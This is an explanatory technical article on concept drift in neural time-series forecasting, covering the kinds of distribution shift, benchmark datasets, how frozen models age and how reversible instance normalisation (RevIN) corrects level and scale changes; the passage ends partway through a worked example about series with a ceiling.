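# Concept drift in deep time-series forecasting: what RevIN, Dish-TS and related normalisation methods correct, and where they fail

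## Forecasting windows and the ways a distribution can shift

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity, such as road traffic, electricity use or influenza cases, from its past values. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts. A network is trained on data from one period and forecasts a later one, when the series may have a higher average, vary more widely or follow a different pattern. Concept drift is a general term for such changes.

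One group of remedies rescales a network's inputs and outputs without changing the network itself. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), the most widely used of these methods, subtracts the mean of each input, divides by the input's standard deviation and undoes both steps on the forecast. Dish-TS, a later method, learns one rescaling for the input and a separate one for the forecast period. How much either method can correct depends on the kind of change, and papers name these kinds inconsistently.

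### Windows, channels and the split in time

A forecasting model f takes the last L values of a series, the lookback window x, and estimates the next H values, the horizon y, as ŷ = f(x). For hourly data, H is usually 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, which is four days to a month. Researchers create examples by sliding a frame of L + H values along one long recording, one step at a time, so a recording of T values yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of x and y.

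Most benchmark datasets contain many parallel series, one for each road sensor or electricity client, and each series is called a channel. The backbone is the forecasting network without any normalisation method attached. *TIFO* (2026), for instance, tests RevIN and three rival methods on the same three backbones: DLinear, a very simple model, and PatchTST and iTransformer, which are both transformers (the architecture that also underlies large language models). Keeping the backbone fixed makes it possible to attribute a change in error to the normalisation.

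Neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so a random split would put near-copies of test examples in the training set. Researchers therefore split the series in time order, usually with the first 70 per cent for training, the next 10 per cent for validation (choosing the model's settings) and the last 20 per cent for testing. *TVNet* (2025) uses these proportions for most of its datasets. Because the test period comes after the training period, the test error includes the effect of any drift in between.

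### Standard normalisation and the error measures

Series come in very different units, and networks train better on inputs of similar size centred on zero. The default preparation is standard normalisation:

x̃ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pair of values for the whole training set. Others, such as *FreqLite* (2026), compute one pair per channel. Both conventions compute μ and σ without the test data, which keeps information about the future out of the model.

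Two measures of error recur throughout the literature, mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE):

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

The sums run over every forecast step and every channel. MSE squares each error, so a few large misses weigh more heavily in it than in MAE.

On standardised data, a constant forecast of zero is a natural baseline for MSE. It equals the training mean and has an MSE of 1 on the training data. On later data with standardised mean m and standard deviation s, its MSE is m² + s². If a channel's mean rises by two training standard deviations and its spread stays the same, the MSE of this forecast rises from 1 to 5.

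Standard normalisation does not remove that rise. It subtracts the same mean from every window and divides by the same standard deviation, so two windows that had different levels before still have different levels afterwards.

MSE values are comparable only when the scaling and the channels match. On the influenza data described below, *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) has a results table where no model's MSE is below 1, a weak result on standardised data. In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) report 0.772 for PatchTST at a horizon of 24 weeks. The first table is for a dataset of seven series, while Zhao, Liu and Prakash forecast a single target series, so we can learn little about the models from the gap in MSE.

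### Marginal and conditional shift

One can treat each pair (x, y) as a draw from a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor describes how often each input occurs, and the second describes what follows a given input. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" in its broad sense, to mean any change over time in the joint distribution, whichever factor it comes from.

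A marginal shift is a change in P(x). For example, if a suburb grows and the road beside it carries more cars every year, windows full of high readings go from rare to common. If a morning with given readings still leads to the same sort of afternoon, P(y | x) has not changed. The general machine-learning literature also calls this virtual drift or covariate shift.

A conditional shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, if a factory drops its night shift, its daytime electricity readings look the same as last year's, but it uses less electricity the following night, so a model trained on last year's data forecasts too high a night-time load. The overview *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists several names for this case, including "real concept drift", "concept shift", "population drift" and "conditional shift". Some authors use "concept drift" only for this case.

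In forecasting, a change in P(y | x) usually soon changes P(x) too, because today's horizon becomes part of tomorrow's lookback window. The readings from the factory's quiet night are at first only unexpected outcomes, but by morning they are part of the input, and P(x) has changed as well.

### Three divisions of the same ground

Zhao and his co-authors, who present the ShifTS framework, define temporal shift as a change in the marginal distributions while the conditional ones stay the same, and concept drift as the reverse. These strict definitions exclude each other, so a case like the factory's fits neither after the first night, though they accept that both kinds occur together in real series. They also depart from the usual set-up by forecasting one target series with the help of other series. By concept drift they mean that the link between those other series and the target has changed.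 For example, a rise in another series may at first go with a rise in the target and later with a fall. They therefore hold that concept drift is not an inherent issue for a single series.

Berthelier and colleagues implicitly disagree, since they illustrate conditional shift with one electricity user whose record contains similar lookback windows followed by different horizons. The factory is another such case. This sense of conditional shift is the one that matters for a forecaster that receives only the past of the series.

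Their scheme distinguishes three kinds of shift. Temporal shift is a difference in P(x) between the training and test periods for the same users. Spatial shift is a difference in P(x) between training users and unseen users over the same period. For example, two solar plants may follow the same daily curve at quite different scales. Conditional shift is a difference in P(y | x) between any two combinations of users and periods. To measure the first two, they hold out some users as well as the later dates, which most benchmark studies do not do.

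*Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats lookback windows as one space and horizons as another. Intra-space shift occurs when the distributions of two lookback windows, ending at different steps u and v, differ by more than a small threshold δ. Because u and v can be any two steps, this includes drift within the training period. Inter-space shift occurs when the distributions of the lookback window and the horizon at the same step u differ by more than δ. Any measure of distance between distributions can be used.

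| Kind of difference | Zhao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Berthelier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal shift over time | temporal shift | intra-space shift | temporal shift |
| Marginal shift between groups of channels | no term | no term | spatial shift |
| Conditional shift | concept drift (from other series to the target) | no term | conditional shift |
| Lookback window against its own horizon | included in temporal shift | inter-space shift | no separate term |

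The last row needs care because inter-space shift and a conditional shift over time are different, and either can occur without the other. But Zhao and colleagues informally describe temporal shift as a difference between the distributions of the lookback window and the horizon, which is inter-space shift. Berthelier and colleagues describe their conditional shift as a more general notion related to inter-space shift.

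If a series rises by exactly one unit per step, the mean of the horizon always exceeds the mean of the lookback window by (L + H)/2. This inter-space shift is large and grows with the horizon, but there is no conditional shift, because the rule connecting past to future, "continue the line", never changes. A model can learn the offset once and rely on it.

Suppose a series fluctuates around zero with a constant spread, and a forecaster predicts each value from the previous one. In the first year, high values tend to be followed by high values, and in the second year by low ones. The input and the horizon have the same mean and standard deviation throughout, so there is no inter-space shift. But P(y | x) has reversed, so a model trained on the first year will make systematic errors in the second. Correcting the offset between window and horizon cannot fix these errors, because there is no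 offset.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in speed, whichever factor changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end points. If the two coincide, the drift is sudden (or abrupt). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Smaller jumps are common. In one client's record from the Electricity data, consumption jumps around the thousandth hour, and the network in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) followed the jump only when it included a simple linear component. For L − 1 steps after such a jump, the lookback window contains values from both sides, so its mean matches neither the old level nor the new one.

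In gradual drift, the old and new behaviour coexist for a while and the new one becomes more frequent, as when a city's commuters switch to working from home one employer at a time. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes continuously, as when a road gets steadily busier.

Recurring drift is the return of an earlier pattern. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it by three times t₁ < t₂ < t₃ with C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂), where C(t) is the pattern at time t. The paper's standard example is seasonal electricity use. Another is public transport use, which differs between workdays and weekends.

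Not everyone counts this as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) describes the hotter weather of each summer as "not drift, just part of the concept", since the change is foreseeable. For a forecaster with a fixed window, whether a cycle acts as drift depends largely on whether it fits inside the window. A lookback of 168 hourly values always includes a whole week, so the input shows where in the week the forecast begins. A lookback of 96 values can run from Monday to Thursday and include no weekend. No common window for hourly data covers a year, so without calendar information the model has no direct record of the previous winter.

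### The three datasets

The Traffic dataset contains hourly road occupancy readings for 2015 and 2016 from 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor, given as a number between 0 and 1.

The Electricity dataset records the consumption of 321 clients in kilowatt-hours. The readings are hourly and run from 2012 to 2014.

The influenza-like illness (ILI) dataset contains seven channels of weekly readings from 2002 to 2020. They record how many patients in the United States saw a doctor with such an illness and what share of all patients they made up.

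The 2017 paper that introduced the benchmark versions of Traffic and Electricity describes "48 months" of traffic data, but the 17,544 hours in the dataset cover exactly two years. Several papers date ILI from 2002 to 2021, but the file has 966 weekly rows (*Rethinking the Power of Timestamps for Robust Time Series Forecasting*, 2024), or about eighteen and a half years, which fits an end in 2020 better.

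Because the data are split by time, the Traffic training set, the first 70% of the data, ends in late May 2016. The test period runs from August to December of that year, so the model has trained on only one earlier autumn. For Electricity, training stops in early February 2014 and testing begins in late May. *AliO* (2026) lists 617 training examples for ILI, against 12,185 for Traffic and 18,317 for Electricity.

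Data collection also matters. *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015), the source of the Electricity data, contains zeros for the period before late-joining clients started, and a false zero for every client during an hour in March when the clocks change. Berthelier and colleagues removed several clients and all constant windows, because a constant window has a standard deviation of zero and dividing by it makes the values explode.

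The ILI data come from a network of outpatient clinics that report each week to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, clinics count patients who have a fever of at least 37.8 °C with a cough or sore throat, and don't need a laboratory test to do so. The count can therefore include other respiratory infections, and the last months of the file fall in 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading.

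The three datasets are not equally good for testing a remedy for drift. Zhao and colleagues left out Traffic and Electricity because strong daily and weekly cycles make both nearly stationary, meaning their statistical properties hardly change over time. For Traffic, they support this with a plot, not a statistical test. Berthelier and colleagues, however, chose a Traffic sensor to illustrate temporal shift. Single sensors may well drift while the dataset as a whole stays fairly steady. ILI drifts strongly between its training and test periods, but it has so few examples that a difference between two methods can easily be due to chance.

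## Measuring what drift costs a model trained on earlier data

A frozen model keeps its parameters from the end of training while the series continues to change. A two-parameter model is enough to show where a frozen model's errors come from.

### A line fitted at the old level

Suppose a series fluctuates around a mean of 100, and 60 per cent of any deviation from the mean carries over to the next step, with random noise on top. The best forecast of the next value y from the current value x is

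y = 40 + 0.6x

which gives 100 when x is 100. Now let the mean rise to 150 while deviations carry over as before. The frozen line forecasts 40 + 0.6 × 150 = 130 on average. That is a bias of −20, which adds (−20)² = 400 to the MSE.

The bias grows with the forecast horizon. If each forecast is fed back into the line to produce the next, the bias at step h is −50 × (1 − 0.6ʰ), which is −20 at the first step, −32 at the second and −46 at the fifth. By the tenth step, the line forecasts almost exactly the old mean, and the bias adds nearly 2,500 to the MSE.

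The line that fits the new period is y = 60 + 0.6x. In raw units this is a conditional shift, because the best forecast after a reading of 120 used to be 112 and is now 132. But if m is the local mean, both lines become

y − m = 0.6 (x − m)

and nothing has changed. Whether a change of level counts as a conditional shift therefore depends on how one writes the data. Instance normalisation exploits this by subtracting the mean of each lookback window. Standard normalisation keeps subtracting 100, so its bias stays at −20.

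The correction takes effect gradually as the window fills with values from the new level. When k of the L values are new, the window mean is still too low and the bias is −20 × (1 − k/L). With L = 96, half of the bias remains after 48 steps. Once all the values are new, estimating m from L noisy readings still adds about 1/L of the noise variance, or roughly 1 per cent, to the MSE.

*Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals* (2026) gives a general rule for linear models. If θ₀ holds the best parameters for the training period and θₖ the best ones for a later period k, the frozen model's extra MSE is

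(θ₀ − θₖ)ᵀ Aₖ (θ₀ − θₖ)

where Aₖ holds the average products of the inputs in the later period. In the example the two parameter sets differ by 20 in the intercept and by nothing in the slope, so the formula again gives 400. The models in that paper imitate a fixed algorithm that turns satellite measurements into greenhouse gas estimates, so the true relation between input and output never changes. The best simple approximation to it can change anyway, much as the best straight line through one stretch of a curve is not the best line through the next.

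### Level, scale and shape

Within one forecast window of H steps, the MSE between the outcomes y and the forecasts f splits exactly into three terms:

MSE = (ȳ − f̄)² + (s_y − s_f)² + 2·s_y·s_f·(1 − r)

ȳ and f̄ are the means of the outcomes and the forecasts over the window, s_y and s_f are their standard deviations (dividing by H), and r is the correlation between them. The terms measure errors in level, scale and shape. If the outcomes have mean 150 and standard deviation 10, and the forecasts have mean 130, standard deviation 6 and correlation 0.9 with the outcomes, the MSE is 400 + 16 + 12 = 428.

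Adding a constant to every forecast in the window changes only the level term. Stretching the forecasts around their mean changes both the scale and shape terms, because s_f appears in both. Neither step changes r. With both adjustments, the error is smallest when the forecast mean equals the observed mean and s_f equals r·s_y, which leaves an error of (1 − r²)·s_y². In the example, this reduces the error from 428 to 19.

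This also means that matching the spread of the outcomes doesn't generally minimise MSE. With a correlation r of 0.5 and s_y = 10, a forecast with the same spread as the outcomes has an MSE of 100, while one with half that spread has an MSE of 75. Normalisation can affect r indirectly by changing the inputs the backbone trains on, but correcting a forecast's shape usually takes a better or more recent model.

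The split between level and shape error should be computed for each window and then averaged. If it is computed over the whole test period at once, a forecaster that runs too high one week and too low the next has almost no level error, and its mistakes are counted as shape error.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *FreshCast* that a series' level becomes outdated first. They used old segments from the same point in the daily or weekly cycle as forecasts, without changing them, and measured how the error grew with the segment's age. On the Traffic data and on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, most of the growth came from the level term. Shifting and stretching each segment to fit the current window began to beat plain copying on most datasets once the segment was two to four weeks old, but not on Traffic, where the level gaps stayed small. Because no trained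 network made these forecasts, the results measure how quickly the data age, and only indirectly how quickly a model does.

Not everyone thinks level is the main remaining difficulty. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepBooTS* that instance normalisation deals with shifts in the mean but leaves the variance unstable. Part of their evidence is that validation error rises early in training while training error falls. Overfitting produces the same curves on data without drift, so this evidence is inconclusive.

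### Why a distance between periods is not a cost

It would be convenient to read the cost of drift from the data alone, without training anything. Berthelier and colleagues measured how far the lookback windows of the test period lie from those of the training period, using the energy distance:

d² = 2·E‖a − b‖ − E‖a − a′‖ − E‖b − b′‖

In this formula, a and a′ are random windows from one group, b and b′ are random windows from the other, ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance and E is an average. The result is zero only when the two groups have the same distribution. They also compared the clients or sensors in the training set with a held-out group in the same way.

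| Dataset | Groups compared | Raw data | Standard normalisation | Instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | training and test periods | 7.09 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Electricity | training and held-out clients | 57.16 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| Traffic | training and test periods | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Traffic | training and held-out sensors | 0.99 | 4.29 | 0.45 |

Berthelier and colleagues compare the figures along each row and conclude that standard normalisation shrinks the gap between periods on Electricity more than instance normalisation does, and that both methods widen the gap on Traffic. But the energy distance depends on the units of the data. Subtracting one constant from every window leaves each ‖a − b‖ unchanged, and dividing by one constant rescales them all equally, so standard normalisation with a single mean and standard deviation only changes the unit.

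The figures fit this explanation. In both rows, the standard value is about 4.3 times the raw value on Traffic and about 1/140 of the raw value on Electricity. Traffic occupancies are small fractions, so dividing by their standard deviation makes them larger. Electricity readings run to thousands of kilowatt-hours for some clients, so the same step makes them much smaller.

Instance normalisation expresses each window in units of its own standard deviation, so 0.64 cannot be compared with 0.05 or 7.09 either. Comparisons within a column are safer. On Traffic, the gap between sensors is three times the gap between periods in the raw data, but only half the gap between periods after instance normalisation. Instance normalisation therefore removed much more of the difference between sensors than of the difference between periods.

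When Berthelier and colleagues compared only the mean and standard deviation of each window, the distance after instance normalisation was necessarily zero on every dataset, because every normalised window has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 0.64 and 0.92 must come from differences in window shape, which shifting or scaling individual windows cannot remove.

Dividing d² by 2·E‖a − b‖ would give a unit-free number between 0 and 1. An alternative is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) applies it to computer-network traffic from Czech academic institutions. Between the first year and the second, the distribution of connection counts changed significantly for 82.6 per cent of the institutions, subnets and addresses compared, with a median statistic of 0.25.

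Even a unitless distance does not measure forecast error. In the worked example, the rise from 100 to 150 moves every window a long way. It adds 400 to the frozen line's error but almost nothing to the error of a line centred on the window mean.

### A test before and after the change

The test error from the usual 7:1:2 split doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because there is no error from before the drift to compare it with. The test months may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) uses a version of the Electricity dataset with training data up to 14 March 2014 and test data from 8 August to 31 December. A high test error could come from drift, the approach of winter or an unusual autumn. For its two datasets with at least a year of test data, the benchmark retrains every month instead.

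A before-and-after test needs a date for the change, which a sudden event such as the 2020 lockdowns provides. The researcher trains and validates a model on data from before that date, holds out the final block of that period as the "before" test, and then uses the same frozen model to forecast an "after" block. Both blocks should cover the same months of the year or, better, a full year each. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) uses a one-year test period so that no single season determines the result. Windows that straddle the change should be evaluated separately, because their errors depend on how many post-change values the lookback window contains.

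The frozen model's error needs two comparisons, and the worked example shows why. Suppose the noise variance is 100 before the change and 150 after it, so the later period is also less predictable. The one-step MSEs are then:

| Forecast | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen line, 40 + 0.6x | 100 | 550 |
| Line refitted to each period | 100 | 150 |
| Line centred on the mean of 96 past values | about 101 | about 152 |
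| Repeat of the last value | 125 | 187.5 |

The frozen line's error rises by 450, but 50 of that comes from the noisier period and would affect any model. The other 400 comes from keeping the old parameters, and is the difference between the frozen line's error of 550 and the refitted line's 150. Repeating the last value is a weak forecast, but it has no parameters to go out of date. The frozen line beats it before the change and has almost three times its error afterwards.

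For a series with a daily or weekly cycle, the equivalent baseline is a seasonal repeat, which copies the value from the same hour one day or one week earlier. Its error must be measured on the same test block as the model's. Zanotti divides each model's error by that of a naive forecast on the training data, which is a sensible way to average over products with very different sales but does not account for a later period being harder to forecast.

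The retrained model should have the same architecture as the frozen one and be trained on about the same amount of data. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), forecasts improved by up to 10 per cent when the neural weather model behind them was fine-tuned on data from 2016–2023 instead of 2016–2020, but the comparison does not show whether newer data or more data made the difference. Koumar and colleagues avoid this problem by always retraining on the most recent year.

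The length of the lookback window needs tuning for each model, on data from before the change. In Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues' *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, the Crossformer model clearly beat the TimeMixer model on weather data with 96 past values but fell behind it with 336. They recommend tuning the length for each model, and chose it from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720.

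An add-on method can also look better than it is when the input window is short. A correction that He and colleagues built from past segments, including some recorded after training, cut the average MSE of ten frozen forecasters by 14.0 per cent with 96 past values and by 5.7 per cent with 720. Most of the gain disappeared when they used only segments from before the end of training, so the frozen models were missing recent information.

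Random seeds set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and a gain smaller than the spread between seeds means little. Both Berthelier and colleagues and Abdelmalak and colleagues average over five seeds in most of their experiments. More seeds cannot show whether one particular test period was unusual, however. For that, the researcher needs several training cutoffs. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of classifiers, averages the score at each distance in time:

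F(ℓ) = meanᵢ M(i, i + ℓ)

M(i, i + ℓ) is the accuracy, in time slice i + ℓ, of a model trained on data up to slice i. Averaging over i prevents one hard slice from being mistaken for ageing. The study also illustrates why decay should not be reported alone. On one image dataset, the larger network, ConvNeXt, had more decay than a small, simple one (9.2 per cent against 7.1), but its average accuracy on later data was also higher (70.6 per cent against 62.3).

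The test can be checked on synthetic series in which the drift starts at a known point. Lebedeva (2026) published three such series in *Time-series drift detection and adaptive retraining*. Two change at step 500, and one changes gradually between steps 400 and 700. A test that finds no increase in forecast error from drift in these series is unlikely to find one in real records.

### How frozen forecasters age

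Neural weather models offer some of the best evidence because their developers publish the training period and others run the models unchanged for years. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) examined FourCastNet, trained on data from 1979 to 2015, and Pangu, trained on data from 1979 to 2017, over the five winters from December 2020 to February 2025. Both forecast land temperatures that were too cold on average. FourCastNet was too cold by 0.35 K two days ahead and 0.45 K nine days ahead, and Pangu by 0.26 K and 0.07 K at the same lead times. The forecast temperatures most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

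This is the error of the frozen line on a much larger scale, with forecasts pulled towards the mean of the training data. The bias was also concentrated where that data was sparse. Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. A forecast that repeated the temperatures from nine days earlier matched the current climate almost exactly, so recent values alone are enough to get the average level right, though that doesn't make it a good daily forecast.

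Landsberg and Barnes report no test of the weather models on winters from inside the training period, so there are no earlier results to compare with the later ones. The forecasts they used also started from an American analysis of the weather, but they scored them against ERA5, the European record on which the models had trained. A steady difference between the two sources could therefore appear as bias.

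Results from a third model in their study, the climate model ACE2, suggest that the pull towards the training mean is real. When started from ERA5, ACE2 was 0.35 K too cold for 1996–2010, although its training data included years on both sides of that period. The period's distance from the bulk of the training data, which centred on about 1975, can explain this bias, whereas calendar age cannot.

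By contrast, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) found no clear deterioration in wind forecasts from two frozen neural models, FourCastNet3 and GraphCast, after the training years. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, they compared the forecasts with readings from 12 stations between 2016 and 2022.

Part of the reason may be that winds there did not shift as temperatures have, but root mean squared error is also insensitive to small biases. The error was about 2.9 metres per second, and a new bias of 0.5 metres per second would raise it by only about 0.04. Reporting the level term separately would make such a bias much easier to see.

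Models of retail sales also lose accuracy slowly. Zanotti tested ten models, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily series from Walmart stores and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, training each model on all the series in a dataset together. Models that went a full year without retraining had errors less than 5 per cent higher than those retrained every week, except for one model that was not a neural network. Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets, so the result cannot be extended to series that drift strongly. The estimated ranges around the Walmart forecasts did get worse with less frequent retraining. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), finds that models trained on many series tolerate infrequent retraining better than models fitted to one series each.

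At the other extreme, a model can be out of date within hours. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) plots the error of two neural networks and a statistical model of airflow against hours since training. One of the networks was most accurate in its first six hours.

Koumar and colleagues provide the longest clean comparison, though they tested a seasonal model, not a neural network. They trained it once on a year of network traffic and ran it for 20 months on 40 series, alongside a copy retrained every 30 days. Their measure, SMAPE, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome and cannot exceed 200 per cent. The frozen model's median SMAPE rose from 25.5 to 123.9 per cent, while the retrained copy's stayed near 29.5. A neural forecaster that receives a window of recent values might well lose accuracy more slowly, since the window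 follows changes of level. Koumar and colleagues recommend reporting each test year separately, because a single overall score can hide worsening accuracy.

Series from a single organisation can also differ in how much updating their models need. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) forecast 16 records of processor and memory use at the bank ING with decision trees, not neural networks. In most cases, retraining a model only when a detector signalled a change in its data gave about the same accuracy as retraining it every month, but monthly retraining was more accurate where the data changed rapidly.

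## Applying reversible instance normalisation (RevIN)

The frozen line 40 + 0.6x went wrong after the change because its intercept depended on the old mean of 100. RevIN computes the level and spread from each lookback window at forecast time, so the backbone's parameters describe only the shape of the series.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Ogasawara and colleagues proposed Adaptive Normalization in 2010 for series whose mean and volatility change over time. Their method divides the values by a moving average, then rescales the result to a fixed range using one minimum and one maximum for the whole training set. They tested it with a neural network on three forecasting problems, where it beat four traditional normalisation methods at both short and long range. Salles's R implementation, *an {TSPred}*, also returns the mean of every window, which users need to convert forecasts back to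 the original units.

Dividing by a moving average cancels a proportional rise but not an added constant. Readings of 90 and 110 around an average of 100 become 0.9 and 1.1. If every reading rises by 100, they become 0.95 and 1.05, so the network receives a flatter series although the fluctuations are the same size.

Passalis, Tefas and colleagues (2019) made the rescaling trainable in *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization*. Their input layer, DAIN, shifts and scales each window, then applies a non-linear gate that suppresses features of little use. It learns to compute the shift from the window's mean and the scale from its standard deviation. But DAIN does not reverse the shift and scaling at the output, so the more completely it removes the level from the input, the less information the network has for forecasting values in the original units.

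In *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) took instance normalisation, which researchers had introduced in 2016 for restyling images, and added a step that applies its exact inverse to the forecast.

### The algorithm

For one channel and one lookback window x of L values, RevIN first computes

μ = (1/L) Σ xᵢ

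σ = √( (1/L) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The forecast then takes five more steps:

1. Normalise the window: x̃ = (x − μ) / σ
2. Apply the learned affine layer: u = α·x̃ + β
3. Run the backbone: z = f(u)
4. Invert the affine layer: ỹ = (z − β) / α
5. Denormalise: ŷ = σ·ỹ + μ

RevIN learns one α and one β per channel during training and uses the same values for every window. It instead recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each window, including in the test period. *RevIN* (2022), a published listing of the code, initialises α to 1 and β to 0, so the affine layer has no effect at the start of training.

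RevIN adds only 2K parameters for K channels. The Electricity data has 321 channels, one per client, so RevIN adds 642 parameters, whereas DAIN needs 3K², or about 309,000.

### The 2022 results and a later re-measurement

According to an online summary of the paper, Kim and colleagues added RevIN to three neural networks: Informer (a transformer), N-BEATS and SCINet. They ran each network with the same settings with and without RevIN, on data that included electricity consumption, air quality, Nasdaq financial series and readings from electricity transformers. Forecast horizons ranged from six hours to 40 days. In a separate test, they fixed the input at 48 values, lengthened the horizon from 48 steps to 960, and found that RevIN helped most on the long forecasts. They also compared RevIN on N-BEATS with six alternatives, including standard normalisation, batch normalisation and DAIN.

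Kim and colleagues also compared the training and test distributions at each step, using SCINet. The distributions barely overlapped in the original data but lined up after normalisation. This is weaker support than it looks, because normalisation guarantees part of the match, as with the energy distances.

In *APT*, Li, Shao and colleagues report more recent results for Informer and several newer backbones, with and without RevIN. Each value below is the average MSE over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, with 336 past values as input. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records from electricity transformers, Exchange contains currency exchange rates, and SparseTSF is a very small forecasting model.

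| Dataset | Informer | Informer + RevIN | iTransformer | iTransformer + RevIN | SparseTSF | SparseTSF + RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.255 | 0.715 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.436 | 0.427 |
| ETTh2 | 2.883 | 0.658 | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.515 | 0.399 |
| Exchange | 1.640 | 0.587 | 0.783 | 0.468 | 0.352 | 0.478 |
| Weather | 0.401 | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.254 | 0.252 |

RevIN cut Informer's error by 30 to 77 per cent. It reduced iTransformer's error by less. With SparseTSF, it made almost no difference on two datasets and raised the error by 36 per cent on Exchange. Gains measured on a 2021 backbone such as Informer are therefore a poor guide to how much RevIN will help a current one.

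### What the rescaling corrects

Leave out the affine layer and ε for the moment. Suppose every value in the window changes from x to x′ = ax + b, with a > 0. The new mean and standard deviation are

μ′ = aμ + b

σ′ = aσ

and the normalised window is

(x′ − μ′) / σ′ = (ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ = x̃

The backbone receives exactly the same input as before and returns the same output ỹ. Denormalising gives

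ŷ′ = σ′ỹ + μ′ = aσỹ + aμ + b = aŷ + b

If the input window is shifted or scaled by a positive factor, the forecast shifts or scales in the same way. This property, called equivariance, holds for any backbone, trained or untrained. Adding the affine layer back preserves it, because α and β are the same for all windows and act on x̃, which the shift or scaling leaves unchanged.

If the true horizon also changes from y to ay + b, each error becomes a(y − ŷ) and the MSE is multiplied by a², which is the same error expressed in the new units. For a pure change of level, a equals 1 and the MSE does not change. In the earlier example, the rise from 100 to 150 does not increase the MSE once the window contains only values from the new level.

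As the proof implies, RevIN corrects a change only if a single map x → ax + b describes it across the whole window and the horizon. If a road's morning peak moves from eight o'clock to ten, no choice of a and b maps the old days onto the new ones. Nor does RevIN help with the factory that drops its night shift, because a window of unchanged daytime readings produces the same forecast as last year. If a is negative, the normalised window changes from x̃ to −x̃, and a backbone that has learned to continue rises may not continue falls equally well.

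For a linear backbone one can write out exactly what RevIN does to the model. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, start from a weight matrix A and a bias c, which with instance normalisation give

ŷ = μ + A(x − μ) + σc

Since μ is an average of the inputs, the terms combine into a single weight matrix whose rows always sum to 1. The bias always scales with the window's standard deviation. Conversely, instance normalisation can produce every model of that form.

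The frozen line breaks both rules because its weight is 0.6 and its bias is a fixed 40. The line centred on the local mean m, y − m = 0.6(x − m), can be rewritten as y = 0.6x + 0.4m, so its weights sum to 1. Instance normalisation thus prevents the model from storing a long-run mean. This helps when the mean moves, but slightly increases the error when it doesn't, by about 1 per cent of the noise variance in the earlier example.

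### A rising window

Take the window 100, 110, 120, 130. Its mean is 115. The deviations are −15, −5, 5 and 15, their squares average 125, and the standard deviation is √125 = 11.18. The normalised window is

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

If the series continues to 140 and 150, the normalised targets are 25 / 11.18 = 2.24 and 35 / 11.18 = 3.13. Both lie far outside the range of the normalised input. Denormalisation adds 115 back to the forecast but does not force it to average 115, so the backbone can still forecast a trend by returning 2.24 and 3.13.

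The windows [1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300] and [5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3] produce the same four inputs and the same two targets. One learned rule therefore covers every straight rising line of this length, whatever its slope or level. Without denormalisation, the backbone would have to output 140, 1,400 and 5.4 for the same input.

Berthelier and colleagues divide by L − 1 instead of L to compute the variance, which would make the standard deviation here 12.91 and the targets 1.94 and 2.71. Either convention works if normalisation and denormalisation both use it, and with 96 past values the two standard deviations differ by only half a per cent.

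### A series with a ceiling

Now suppose the series cannot rise above 135, just as a road sensor's occupancy cannot exceed 1 and a solar plant cannot exceed its maximum output. After 100, 110, 120 and 130, the next two values are 135 and 135, and the normalised targets are 1.79 and 1.79. After 50, 60, 70 and 80, the series is still well below the limit, so the next two values are 90 and 100, and the normalised targets are 2.24 and 3.13.

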